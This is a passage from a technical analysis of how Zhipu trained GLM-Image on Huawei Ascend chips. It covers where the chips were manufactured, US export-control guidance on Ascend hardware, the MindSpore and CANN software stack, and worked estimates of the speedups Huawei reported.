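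The evidence on the 910C is firmer because TechInsights made its findings public itself. TechInsights (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that it had analysed the chip, and by October it had announced that TSMC made the dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'* identifies as HBM2E, an older type of the stacked memory that sits beside the computing die.

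Zhipu's server doesn't use the 910C, but TSMC's response links that chip to the 910B. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed from the 910B in October 2024, and that production and sales had since stopped. This supports the earlier report about the 910B, which had relied on anonymous sources. Notebookcheck also cites an estimate that Huawei would build 653,000 910C chips from about 1.3 million TSMC dies. A stockpile of that size would mean that TSMC supplied a large part of Huawei's production.

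CSET's conclusion about SMIC and the teardown results can both be right if Huawei used dies from both factories. The share that SMIC made is unknown. TechInsights examined only a few chips, which is enough to prove that TSMC dies were in use but not to show how common they were. Samsung and SK Hynix probably supplied memory for the 910B as well as the 910C, because CSET found that the 910B uses the same type of memory that TechInsights found in the 910C, but no published teardown identifies the 910B's memory. The reports also don't cover the Kunpeng processors or the server's network chips.

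Nobody outside the companies can tell where the dies in Zhipu's servers came from. The purchase date would help, since a chip Huawei assembled long after October 2024 is more likely to come from SMIC, but the stockpile makes even that less certain. Zhipu has not disclosed when it got the servers or whether it owns them. If it rented them from a data centre, it may not know which factory made the chips either.

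It is therefore safe to say that the chips used for training were designed in China, but it hasn't been proven that they were made there. Some or all of them may have come from a source that is now closed, so the run doesn't show that China's own factories can supply enough of this hardware.

### US rules on using Ascend chips

The US government regards Ascend chips as likely products of American technology, wherever Huawei had them made. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published this position on 13 May 2025 in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. General Prohibition 10 is an existing rule that bans people from buying, selling, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export law in connection with it. In the guidance, BIS presumes that the ban applies to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

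BIS reasons that such a chip was probably either designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology, and often both. US law would then have required a licence to send the design to the factory, and another to send the finished chip back. If a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, was involved, there could be a further requirement. If nobody obtained the licences, the chip is the product of a violation, and anyone who knowingly uses it risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. This applies to SMIC's chips as well as TSMC's. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse or test it, as TechInsights does.

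The guidance creates a presumption against using Ascend chips but does not declare every use illegal. A user can try to rebut the presumption by confirming with the supplier that the necessary licences exist. The practical effect on Zhipu is probably small because it was already on the Entity List. A company with customers or suppliers in the United States would risk far more by copying Zhipu's approach.

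BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of general prohibition 10*, showed no change to it as of May 2026. At the end of that month, BIS issued separate guidance on exporting advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that these exports need a licence.

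A broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. None of the changes in its summary removes the presumption about Ascend chips. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer was subject to export controls, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. An order like Sophgo's, through which Huawei came to have TSMC dies, would now be harder to fill.

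## MindSpore and CANN: the software that replaced CUDA tools

Software must translate a Python program into instructions for an Ascend chip's cube and vector cores before the chip can run it. On Nvidia hardware, developers usually use PyTorch and CUDA for this. Zhipu used MindSpore and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Zhipu hasn't described what the change involved, so the evidence on how hard these tools are to use comes from other teams with Ascend chips, and Zhipu's experience may have been different.

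### The layers between Python and the chip

Huawei divides CANN into several parts, most of which have a close counterpart on Nvidia's side:

| Layer | Huawei | Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | MindSpore | PyTorch |
| Operator library | CANN's operator library | cuBLAS and cuDNN |
| Language and compiler for new operators | Ascend C and BiSheng | CUDA C++ and its compiler |
| Communication between chips | HCCL | NCCL |
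| Runtime | CANN runtime | CUDA runtime |
| Driver | Ascend driver | Nvidia driver |
| Chip | Ascend NPU | Nvidia GPU |

The operator library contains ready-made kernels, small programs that each carry out one operator on the chip. If a kernel is missing, developers can write one in Ascend C, and the BiSheng compiler turns it into the chip's instructions. The runtime reserves memory and schedules the kernels, and the driver passes them to the hardware. CANN also has a graph engine, which optimises long sequences of operators together. On Nvidia chips, the framework does most of this optimisation.

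HCCL moves data between chips, as NCCL can for PyTorch. MindSpore loads HCCL when a program runs on Ascend and offers its routines to developers as operators, according to MindSpore's *Distributed Training Design*.

McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* traces CANN's development back to at least 2019, twelve years after Nvidia released CUDA.

### One training step

Suppose the generator has to multiply a table of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, by a 4,096-by-4,096 table of parameters. MindSpore's *Multi-level Pipeline* describes three tasks that the host must finish before the device can start:

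1. Python reaches the line with the multiplication and calls MindSpore's operator for it.
2. MindSpore works out the shape of the result, here 1,000 by 4,096. Its name for this task is InferShape.
3. In the Resize task, it decides how to cut the tables into blocks that fit the chip's small buffers, and how much memory the operator needs.
4. In the Launch task, it requests the memory and sends the kernel to the device through CANN's runtime and the driver.
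5. The cube cores multiply the blocks.

The host repeats this for every operator. If the host takes 50 microseconds per operator and the device takes 20, the device is idle 60% of the time. One of the changes Huawei reported for GLM-Image was meant to reduce this idle time.

During the forward pass, MindSpore builds the list of operators for the backward pass. The device then runs these operators, HCCL combines the gradients from all the chips, and a final group of operators updates the parameters. A fault in any layer of the stack can therefore slow down or spoil a step, even if the developer's Python code is correct.

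### Dynamic and static graphs

A model's graph is the network of its operators and the data that passes between them. In dynamic graph mode, which Huawei says it improved for GLM-Image, the framework sends out operators one at a time as the Python program runs. Developers can write ordinary Python, stop at any line and inspect the values. The OpenMLSys textbook chapter *Generating a Computational Graph* says many deep learning researchers prefer this style. The drawbacks are that the host has to do work for every operator and the framework can't optimise operators it hasn't reached yet.

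In static graph mode, MindSpore compiles the code before running it. The compiler has access to all the operators at once, so it can merge neighbouring ones and plan memory use. Huawei's documentation for its MindStudio developer tools describes this mode as fast to train but hard to debug. Compilation also takes time. The tutorial *静态图高级编程技巧*, reposted on the Chinese developer site CSDN, gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter Pangu model from Huawei whose graph had 135,000 operators and took nearly three hours to compile.

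Part of the reason for that size is pipeline parallelism, in which engineers place different layers on different chips and send the data through in small portions. The tutorial gives the size of the graph on one chip as

*operators per chip = operators in the whole model ÷ stages × portions*

With 8 stages and 64 portions, each chip gets a graph eight times as large as the original model's.

Developers can also combine the modes by running a program dynamically and compiling selected functions. MindSpore's *Graph Construction* describes three ways to do this:

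- The "ast" method translates the source code and accepts only a restricted form of Python.
- The "bytecode" method compiles what it can and runs the rest dynamically, so the code always works but may not get much faster.
- The "trace" method records the operators used in one run and replays them. If the code treats large and small pictures differently and the recorded run had a small one, it will treat every later picture as small.

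Compiling helps most with large functions that run many times with the same kind of input. The compiler has to recompile a function if an input it treats as a constant changes. Neither company has disclosed whether Zhipu compiled any part of GLM-Image or why it chose dynamic mode. The flexibility of dynamic mode would have been useful for a new design that processes pictures of different sizes.

### Streams

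A stream is a queue of work that the chip carries out in order. If calculation and communication share one stream, 30 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of communication take 40 in total. Giving each its own stream can cut the total to little more than 30, because the chip can send the gradients of one layer while it calculates those of the next.

This works only when neither task needs the other's result. If one does, the program must add a marker called an event to make one stream wait for the other. Without it, an operator may read data before it arrives. Because this depends on timing, the error may not appear in every run. MindSpore lets developers control streams and events from Python.

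### How chips divide the work

In data parallelism, the chips average their gradients in every step. With optimiser sharding, each chip also updates only some of the parameters. This relies on two communication operations, reduce-scatter and all-gather. Reduce-scatter adds up the numbers from all chips and leaves each chip with one part of the total. All-gather collects the parts and gives every chip the complete set.

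Take two chips and a model with four parameters, all equal to 10, and a learning rate of 0.1:

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from its own data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| After reduce-scatter | 6, 8 | 10, 12 |
| Divided by two for the average | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Updated parameters | 9.7, 9.6 | 9.5, 9.4 |
| After all-gather | 9.7, 9.6, 9.5, 9.4 | 9.7, 9.6, 9.5, 9.4 |

Sharding produces the same result as giving both chips all four averages and having both make all four updates, but each chip stores Adam's running averages for only two parameters. It doesn't increase traffic, because giving both chips all four averages would also mean sending two numbers each way twice. With sharding across eight chips, GLM-Image's generator needs 33.75 GB per chip.

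The version in MindSpore's *Optimizer Parallel* also divides the stored parameters, so the chips have to gather them before use. At its highest setting, the chips gather the parameters again for the backward pass instead of keeping them in memory. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on this kind of sharding for Ascend, recommends dividing the model among chips joined by fast links and keeping a complete copy in each such group when only slow links connect the groups. In a cluster of Atlas 800T A2 servers, that would mean one copy per server.

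Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside a layer. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the parameters form a table with the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct output is (13, 16), and two chips can calculate it in two ways:

- If chip A holds the first column and chip B the second, A calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 and B calculates 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. An all-gather then gives both chips the full output.
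- If each chip holds one row, A gets (3, 4) and B gets (10, 12). A reduce-scatter adds them and leaves 13 on A and 16 on B.

Tensor parallelism requires the chips to communicate in every layer, and they often cannot continue until the data arrives. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei trained large language models with MindSpore on Ascend. They kept tensor parallelism within single machines to avoid slow traffic between machines. The MindSpore post on GLM-Image mentions a faster version of reduce-scatter and all-gather for tensor parallelism, so Zhipu probably used tensor parallelism too, but the post does not specify for which part of the model.

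### Moving a model from PyTorch and CUDA

Code written for Nvidia chips usually names "cuda" as the device, and changing that word is rarely enough to make the code work on Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a first-hand field study of moving two systems from Nvidia GPUs to Ascend, describes the work as "far from a recompile". It traces many failures to the chip, the compiler, the operator library and Huawei's inference software rather than to the models. Both systems only ran finished models. Training also needs backward operators and an optimiser, so developers have more to check.

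MindSpeed is Huawei's library for speeding up the training of large models. Huawei's *MindSpeed MindSpore后端介绍* lists which MindSpeed features work with MindSpore. In the version it describes, from about the end of 2025, these included tensor parallelism and a fast attention kernel, but only one of the six features specific to multimodal models.

When a kernel is missing, developers can often build the same calculation from simpler operators. This is slower because each operator writes its result to memory and the next one reads it back. Liu and colleagues combined a matrix multiplication, a change of shape and a change of number format into one kernel, which performed about 85% better than the three separate ones. The effect on a whole training step would be much smaller.

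A kernel written in CUDA C++ doesn't run on Ascend and has to be rewritten. In Ascend C, the kernel copies a block of data from main memory into an on-chip buffer, runs the calculation and copies the result back, with queues to keep these stages in order. A vector core's 192 KB buffer holds 98,304 two-byte numbers. Adding two lists takes space for both inputs and the output, so a block can contain at most 32,768 numbers from each list. The last block is often shorter and needs separate handling.

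*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes an AI system that repairs Ascend C kernels. The paper lists number formats, memory alignment and block edges as common sources of error. Language models almost never wrote a correct Ascend C kernel on the first attempt, partly because they had seen few examples in training. Many of their kernels compiled but produced wrong numbers, which is harder to notice than a crash.

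Even correct kernels can give slightly different results on two makes of chip, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations affects the result. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, since the format cannot represent 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050.

Engineers have to decide which differences are harmless. Liu and colleagues compared each operator with a more precise calculation on a CPU and allowed larger errors for operators that add more numbers. For 16-bit operators, their tolerance rose from 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.2 for 200,000. They also found that very small inputs could make an acceptable error serious. When an operator multiplies many numbers together, its backward pass includes a division, and dividing by a tiny number magnified errors from the forward pass.

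For whole models, the same team starts with a tiny version on one chip and compares the loss on both types of hardware. If the initial loss differs, the fault is probably in the forward pass. If it matches but the results diverge later, the backward pass or the optimiser is more likely the cause. The team then adds chips and enlarges the model until the difference appears, and compares the intermediate values.

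Before the official start of one project with thousands of chips, the loss diverged between two hardware platforms. The forward pass matched but the backward pass did not. One framework was applying weight decay differently, a standard step that shrinks the parameters slightly during training, so replacing the chips or rewriting the kernels would not have fixed the problem.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) provides outside evidence on accuracy by comparing the outputs of 87,840 test models that ran on every platform in the study. On Ascend, 5.1% of them deviated, compared with 14.1% on Apple's Mac. The study also found 13 faulty operators on Huawei's platform, most with "backward" in their names, and suggested that the platform may be less suitable for training. The operators it names have PyTorch labels, so the tests probably didn't use MindSpore. The faults are still relevant to MindSpore if they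 were in CANN, which PyTorch and MindSpore both use on Ascend.

**Weight conversion.** GLM-Image's generator started from GLM-4-9B-0414, so Zhipu had to load that model's parameters into its training software. Frameworks can use different file formats and different names for the same parameters. *教你如何基于MindSpore进行ChatGLM微调*, JeffDing's Huawei Cloud community guide to fine-tuning an older Zhipu language model, shows the usual procedure, which is to merge the downloaded parameters into one PyTorch file and then run a script that converts it to a MindSpore file. This is among the easier parts of moving to another framework, and comparing the outputs of the original and converted models will expose most mistakes.

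McMahon quotes a developer who used the 910B for six months as an intern and called the experience "a road full of pitfalls". The developer could rarely find solutions online, and Huawei's engineers solved some of the problems. McMahon also cites a Financial Times report that Huawei sent teams to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help move their training code. These accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and forum complaints don't show how common the problems were.

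The tools also have limits. MindStudio's precision debugger can itself change the loss, according to its documentation. Faults may also occur at a much lower level than the developer's code. When Liu and colleagues trained with many very short operators, the chips switched to a power-saving mode mid-run and slowed down. Changing a firmware threshold raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 devices, but few customers could have found and fixed the problem without Huawei.

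### PyTorch on Ascend

Developers can use Ascend chips without MindSpore. Huawei's adapter torch_npu connects PyTorch directly to CANN. The Brussels think tank Bruegel believes this lowers the largest barrier to switching away from Nvidia, because developers can keep the framework they know. The adapter is separate from PyTorch's main code. According to McMahon, a Huawei engineer acknowledged at a 2024 meeting that hardware support maintained outside the main code often has stability problems, because nobody automatically tests changes in PyTorch against it.

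For multimodal models, Huawei itself puts more effort into the PyTorch route than into MindSpore. *MindSpeed-MM*, its training package for such models, supports the Atlas 800T A2, and every commercial release in the package's version table combines PyTorch, torch_npu and CANN. It added support for Zhipu's GLM-4.1V, which analyses images, in July 2025. Huawei also offered a MindSpore version that supported far fewer models, including Zhipu's video generator CogVideoX. Around mid-2026, the developers removed references to MindSpore from the main documentation.

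A third option, MSAdapter, lets developers write PyTorch-style code that runs on MindSpore. According to MindSpore's *MSAdapter, an Adaptation Tool for Efficiently Porting PyTorch Code*, the tool's commands have the same names and functions as PyTorch's. MindSpeed's MindSpore version uses MSAdapter, so a training script can contain `import torch` and still run on MindSpore.

Estimates of MindSpore's use vary widely. Pepy.tech's *mindspore* page, which counts downloads from the main Python package index, lists about 1.05 million in total and 28,259 in the most recent 30 days. These counts include automated downloads but exclude copies obtained from Huawei or a Chinese mirror. Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* reports a claim that MindSpore had nearly 30% of the Chinese market in 2024. Downloads and market share measure different things, but both figures are consistent with MindSpore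 having some large users in China and few users elsewhere. One large user is China Telecom, which used MindSpore to train a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

Huawei has also tried to attract developers by opening CANN's source code. It announced the plan in August 2025, and China Daily (2025) contrasted the move with Nvidia's closed CUDA. The release was complete by February 2026, according to gmt8press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Outside developers can now inspect and repair faulty operators themselves. Zhipu finished GLM-Image before the release was complete, so it probably relied more on Huawei's engineers than a team starting today would.

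### What the published code shows

Zhipu released GLM-Image for transformers and diffusers, two Hugging Face libraries that the code in the *GLM-Image* model card uses with PyTorch. The code in GitCode's *GLM-Image* guide for Ascend loads the same parameters through diffusers and uses torch_npu to connect PyTorch to the chip. It differs from the model card's code mainly in the device name, which is "npu" instead of "cuda".

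The finished model therefore runs on Ascend without MindSpore, but this doesn't establish how Zhipu wrote the training code. Zhipu could have written it for MindSpore and converted the parameters afterwards with a script. It could also have written PyTorch-style code and run it on MindSpore through MSAdapter, which would have made a PyTorch release easier.

Some evidence suggests that the training used the MSAdapter route. The generator is too large to train on a 64 GB chip without being split in some way. MindSpore's own optimiser sharding requires static graph mode, but Huawei described improvements to dynamic mode. Huawei's MindSpeed offers another form of sharding that works with MindSpore. MindSpeed's list of special operators also includes two that appear to match ones in the MindSpore post: COC, which overlaps calculation with communication, and a version of Adam that also keeps a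 running average of the parameters.

Huawei recommends that optimiser for diffusion models, but the same MindSpeed page marks it as unsupported with MindSpore. Huawei may have given Zhipu an unpublished version, or Zhipu may have trained the diffusion decoder on Ascend through PyTorch. If Zhipu used PyTorch, the claim about Chinese chips would still hold for the whole model, but the claim about MindSpore would apply only to the generator.

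## The speed and stability changes Huawei reported

The only published engineering account of the GLM-Image run is a passage of four short paragraphs in the MindSpore post. Huawei's engineers wrote there that the large volume of text and pictures had strained both memory and speed, and they listed their changes:

| Change | Problem | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelined dispatch | One CPU thread sent operators to the chips too slowly | 20% in training performance |
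| Separate streams | Calculation and communication waited for each other | 10% in training performance |
| AdamW fused with a running average | The loss swung up and down late in diffusion training | Steadier convergence, no figure |
| COC | Tensor-parallel communication held up calculation | 15% in communication efficiency |

"Training performance" most likely means throughput, the amount of data the system processes per second. If so, a 20% gain shortens each training step by a sixth (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), and a 10% gain shortens it by an eleventh.

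### Pipelined dispatch

Before the change, a single thread on the host prepared every operator. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs on one CPU core at a time. The server's Kunpeng processors have dozens of cores each, so most cores were idle while the accelerators waited for work.

MindStudio Insight's *基于Linux Kernel Trace的Host Bound问题分析*, a guide to diagnosing slow dispatch on Huawei's machines, describes it as a frequent problem in working systems, for both training and inference. Its three standard remedies are tying the program to particular CPU cores, pipelining, and switching to a different memory allocation library. Of these, Huawei mentioned only pipelining for GLM-Image.

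Pipelining splits the host's work into stages that run at the same time on different threads. One thread runs the Python program, another works out the shape of each operator's result, and a third sends the operator to the chip. MindSpore's documentation divides the work slightly differently, with one queue each for InferShape, Resize and Launch. In both versions, the Python program passes a placeholder for each operator's result to the next operator, so it can continue before the result is ready.

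Suppose that Python, shape inference and dispatch take 12 microseconds each, and that the chip then needs 30 microseconds to run the operator. These figures are invented, and the table gives the start and end of each task in microseconds:

| Operator | One thread: host | One thread: chip | Pipelined: host | Pipelined: chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–36 | 36–66 | 0–36 | 36–66 |
| 2 | 36–72 | 72–102 | 12–48 | 66–96 |
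| 3 | 72–108 | 108–138 | 24–60 | 96–126 |
| 4 | 108–144 | 144–174 | 36–72 | 126–156 |

With one thread, the chip finishes operator 1 at 66 microseconds and then waits until 72 for operator 2. It completes one operator every 36 microseconds and idles for a sixth of the time. With pipelining, the host still spends 36 microseconds on each operator, but it works on several at once. The next operator is therefore always ready, and the chip completes one every 30 microseconds, which is 20% faster.

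Even in the one-thread version, the host prepares operator 2 while the chip runs operator 1. Nvidia systems overlap work in the same way. *CUDA Streams and Events*, by calwoo, explains that the host puts a command in a queue and moves on without waiting for the GPU. A developer who times a matrix multiplication without waiting for it to finish therefore measures only how long it took to submit. Huawei's change also overlaps steps within the host's own work.

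The slowest stage limits the gain. If Python took 34 of the 36 microseconds, pipelining could only reduce the interval to 34. The pipeline also stops whenever the program has to read a computed value from the chip, for example to print the loss or to decide which line of code to run next.

If Huawei's 20% figure is right, the chips spent at least a sixth of each step waiting for the host before pipelining was added. The wait could have been longer, since pipelining may not have removed all of it.

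The gain also suggests how much work each operator contained. At its peak rate, a 910B3 needs about 114 microseconds to multiply 1,000 tokens by a 4,096-by-4,096 table of parameters. A simple vector operation on the same tokens takes about 10 microseconds, the time needed to read them from memory and write them back. A host that spends 36 microseconds per operator keeps up with the multiplications but falls behind on the vector operations. With 10,000 tokens, both operations take ten times as long, and the host keeps up with both. Slow dispatch therefore slows training most when each chip gets small portions of work. Limited memory can force engineers to use small portions, and tensor parallelism shrinks them further by dividing each multiplication among several chips. Either could have happened here.

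### Separate streams and a shared memory pool

Pipelining keeps the queue full, but a chip with one queue still stops calculating whenever it reaches a communication operator, so Huawei's engineers gave calculation and communication separate streams. The MindSpore post lists three sources of communication traffic in multimodal training: synchronising text gradients, broadcasting image features, and the mix of methods used to divide the model among chips.

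They also gave different groups of chips separate communication streams. A chip can belong to one group within its server and another that spans servers. Suppose it has to send 1 GB of gradients to another server at 25 GB/s, which takes 40 milliseconds, and 0.1 GB to a neighbouring chip at about 392 GB/s, which takes 0.26 milliseconds. In a single stream, the small transfer could wait 40 milliseconds for the large one to finish, even though they use different links.

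MindSpore's *Multi-stream Concurrency* describes an automatic version of this technique, in which the software identifies the communication operators, assigns them to their own streams, and inserts the necessary events. CUDA streams follow the same basic rules, according to *Multithreading and CUDA Concurrency* (2021), training slides from OLCF, a US supercomputing centre.

The shared memory pool is the harder part. If calculation needs up to 30 GB and communication up to 10 GB, two separate pools have to reserve 40 GB, even if the two peaks never coincide. A shared pool can be smaller, which matters on a 64 GB chip, but it creates a risk of overwriting data that is still in use. MindSpore's *Illustration of stream management* gives an example in dynamic graph mode:

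1. The first stream produces a table of numbers.
2. The host tells the second stream to carry out a long calculation and then add 1 to every number in the table.
3. The Python program deletes the table, so the host marks its memory as free.
4. The first stream gets the same memory for a new result and writes to it.
5. The second stream finishes its long calculation, reads the memory and adds 1 to the wrong numbers.

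The program keeps running but produces wrong output. In a training run, the error could look like an unexplained jump in the loss. MindSpore prevents this by attaching an event to any memory that a second stream uses, so the pool doesn't reuse that memory until the second stream has finished with it. In PyTorch, developers who use several streams have to mark such memory themselves with `record_stream`.

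If the pool cannot find enough free space, the protection briefly stops the streams from running independently, because MindSpore waits for all outstanding events before it tries again. Nvidia's CUDA guide describes a similar problem, in which the ordinary commands for reserving and releasing memory make all streams on a GPU synchronise. Nvidia's newer allocator avoids this by placing those commands in the streams themselves.

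Ascend's *图内多流表达功能(aclgraph)*, a Huawei guide to using several streams for inference, advises against using them when the cube cores are already fully busy, because the extra scheduling can slow the program down. This warning mainly applies to calculations that compete for the same cores. Communication uses the cube cores much less, but it competes with calculation for memory bandwidth.

If separate streams produced the reported 10% speedup, they shortened each step by an eleventh, or about 9%. The chips must therefore have originally spent at least that share of each step on communication with no calculation running alongside. The true share was probably higher, since separate streams cannot overlap every transfer with calculation.

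### AdamW and the running average

A fused operator does the work of several operators in one kernel. Huawei named two for GLM-Image. The first combines AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the parameters. Ascend's *ApplyFusedEmaAdam* describes such an operator for the Atlas A2 series, probably the one in the post or close to it.

For each parameter *w* with gradient *g*, the operator makes the following updates. The numbers are Ascend's default settings:

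1. *m = 0.9m + 0.1g*, a running average of the gradients.
2. *v = 0.999v + 0.001g²*, a running average of their squares.
3. *M = m ÷ (1 − 0.9ᵗ)* and *V = v ÷ (1 − 0.999ᵗ)*, where *t* is the number of the step. This corrects for both averages having started at zero.
4. *w = w − r × (M ÷ (√V + ε) + λw)*, where *r* is the learning rate, *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and *λ* sets the weight decay.
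5. *s = 0.9999s + 0.0001w*, the running average of the parameter itself.

For example, if a parameter starts at 1, with a gradient of 2, a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, *m* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.004 in the first step. The correction changes these to 2 and 4. The parameter then moves by 0.001 × 2 ÷ √4, from 1 to 0.999. Its running average, which also started at 1, moves only to 0.9999999.

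Because *s* moves so slowly, it smooths out swings. If a parameter keeps jumping between 0.9 and 1.1, its average settles to within about 0.000005 of 1. But the average also lags behind real improvements, because it reflects roughly the last 10,000 steps.

Finished diffusion models often use only the averaged parameters, according to notes on the technique by a developer called vinesmsuic. This supports Huawei's general point about stability. The post credits the fused operator with reducing swings in the loss late in diffusion training, but the equations don't quite support that wording. In Ascend's version, *s* appears only in the last update and never affects *w*, so the gradients, the parameters and the ordinary training loss would be the same without *s*. Only a loss measured with the averaged parameters would be steadier.

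They may have measured it that way, or Huawei may have used a different version that copies the average back into the model. The post might also be loosely worded, as it is elsewhere. In any case, the steadier results would come from averaging, not fusion, because running the same updates as separate operators gives the same numbers apart from rounding. MindSpore's *Pre-trained Model Average Weight Consolidation* describes another way to average parameters, with its own EMA option, so averaging doesn't depend on this operator.

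Fusion should save time for two reasons. First, it reduces memory traffic. The updates need very little arithmetic, so the chip spends most of the time moving numbers to and from its main memory. Separate operators pass every intermediate result through that memory. A fused operator reads *g*, *w*, *m*, *v* and *s* once and writes the last four once, for nine transfers per parameter.

The table estimates the difference for GLM-Image's 7-billion-parameter decoder, spread over eight chips. It assumes 4-byte numbers and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s per chip:

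| Version | Operators | Transfers per parameter | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation separate | 10 | 25 | 55 ms |
| Fused AdamW, separate average | 3 | 12 | 26 ms |
| Everything fused | 1 | 9 | 20 ms |

In a two-second step, going from the first version to the last would save less than 2% of the time. If the engineers already had a fused AdamW, adding the average to it would save about 0.3%.

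The second reason is that fusion leaves fewer operators to dispatch. Frameworks store a model's parameters in many separate tables, and the simplest kind of optimiser issues its operators for each table in turn. With 500 tables, that means 5,000 operators without fusion and 500 with it. At the invented rate of 36 microseconds per operator, a single host thread would need 180 milliseconds without fusion and 18 with it. Fusion would thus relieve the same bottleneck as pipelining, and would probably save more time by reducing dispatch than by reducing memory traffic. MindStudio's *Examples for Fused Operator API Replacement During Migration to Ascend* recommends that PyTorch users first replace the standard optimiser with a fused one, and says that this usually brings a significant benefit.

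The average also takes 4 bytes of memory per parameter, which adds 28 GB to the 112 GB that the decoder needs under the standard recipe.

### COC and tensor-parallel communication

Separate streams can hide communication only if the chip has another calculation to do in the meantime. In tensor parallelism it often doesn't, because a multiplication produces the numbers that the chips have to exchange next. COC avoids this problem by splitting both the multiplication and the exchange into pieces, so the chip can send the results for the first block of rows while it multiplies the second.

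Huawei Cloud's *Configuration Optimization* (2025) describes a switch for COC in Huawei's language-model training package, so the technique existed at least two months before GLM-Image came out. The switch splits the large multiplications and the communication next to them. A setting called sequence parallelism also divides the tokens among the chips between multiplications. When it is on, the chips communicate through all-gather and reduce-scatter instead of all-reduce, which gives every chip the complete total. The post on GLM-Image mentions only all-gather and reduce-scatter, so the engineers probably had sequence parallelism on. That would make sense on 64 GB chips, because it reduces the activations each chip has to store.

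COC may have been unfinished. MindSpeed, the library that contains Huawei's version, lists the operator with a cross in the "Released" column. A customer repeating the run with public software might find COC less well supported than the other features.

Huawei has not published measurements of COC from the GLM-Image run, but it has published some for MC², a closely related family of operators. Ascend's *MC² Operator Performance Optimization* gives an example on the Atlas A2 series with eight participants. The multiplication took 803 microseconds and the all-reduce took 1,071, for a total of 1,874 when run one after the other. After the engineers split the 4,096 rows into one block of 512 and four of 896 and overlapped the two tasks, the total fell by 32.7% to 1,262 microseconds.

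Perfect overlap would have been faster still, at around 1,171 microseconds. That minimum includes about 100 microseconds to prepare the first block, before communication can start. The actual time was longer because small blocks are less efficient and the two tasks compete for memory bandwidth. According to Ascend's guide, these losses can outweigh the benefit. In one of its examples, engineers split a 200-microsecond multiplication in half. Overlap saves 100 microseconds if each half takes 100, but if each half still takes 200, the split version is 50 microseconds slower than the original.

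CANN's *基于CCU通信的AllGatherMatmul算子样例* reports a smaller gain on the newer Ascend 950, where the time for an all-gather and a matrix multiplication fell from 1,635 to 1,315 microseconds. Both results are for a single pair of operations with matrix sizes the engineers chose, so a whole training step would gain less.

The 15% that Huawei reported for GLM-Image is difficult to interpret because the post doesn't define "communication efficiency". If it means that communication became 15% faster, the effect on the whole step depends on the share *c* of the step that this communication took up before:

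*speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ 1.15)*

| Share of the step | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 5.5% |

If it instead means that COC hid 15% of the communication time, a 20% share would give a gain of 3.1%. Either way, the share includes only the tensor-parallel communication that the chips still had to wait for. COC was therefore probably a much smaller improvement than the first two, even though its percentage falls between theirs. In the MC² example, the time saved was 57% of the communication time, so 15% is also modest for this technique.

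### Combining the figures

Huawei did not publish a combined figure for the first two gains. If they multiply, the system became 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as fast, and a 60-day job would take about 45 days. Whether they multiply depends on how Huawei's engineers measured each gain.

Suppose the host needs 120 milliseconds to issue all the operators in a step, while the chip needs 91 for calculation and 9 for communication. The step takes 120 milliseconds, and separate streams alone would save nothing because the chip is already waiting for the host. Pipelining alone would cut the step to 100 milliseconds, making it 20% faster. Adding separate streams after that would cut it to 91, making it a further 10% faster. The gains multiply here only because the engineers measured the second change after making the first.

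If Huawei tested pipelining and separate streams individually against the original system, and they saved time in different parts of the training step, the combined speedup would be 1.35x. If separate streams saved only time that pipelining would also have saved, it would be 1.2x. If the percentages refer to reductions in step time rather than increases in throughput, compounding the two reductions gives 1.39x.

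These totals are relative gains, so they don't give the system's final speed. A gain of 1.32 times could have raised utilisation from 15% to about 20%, which would be poor, or from 30% to about 40%, which would be respectable.

Large percentage gains can reflect a weak starting point, as with the firmware threshold that had been slowing China Telecom's run. The same may be true of the GLM-Image gains. Pipelined dispatch and separate streams are general MindSpore features, and the post doesn't say whether Huawei developed them further for Zhipu or compared the run with one that had them switched off.

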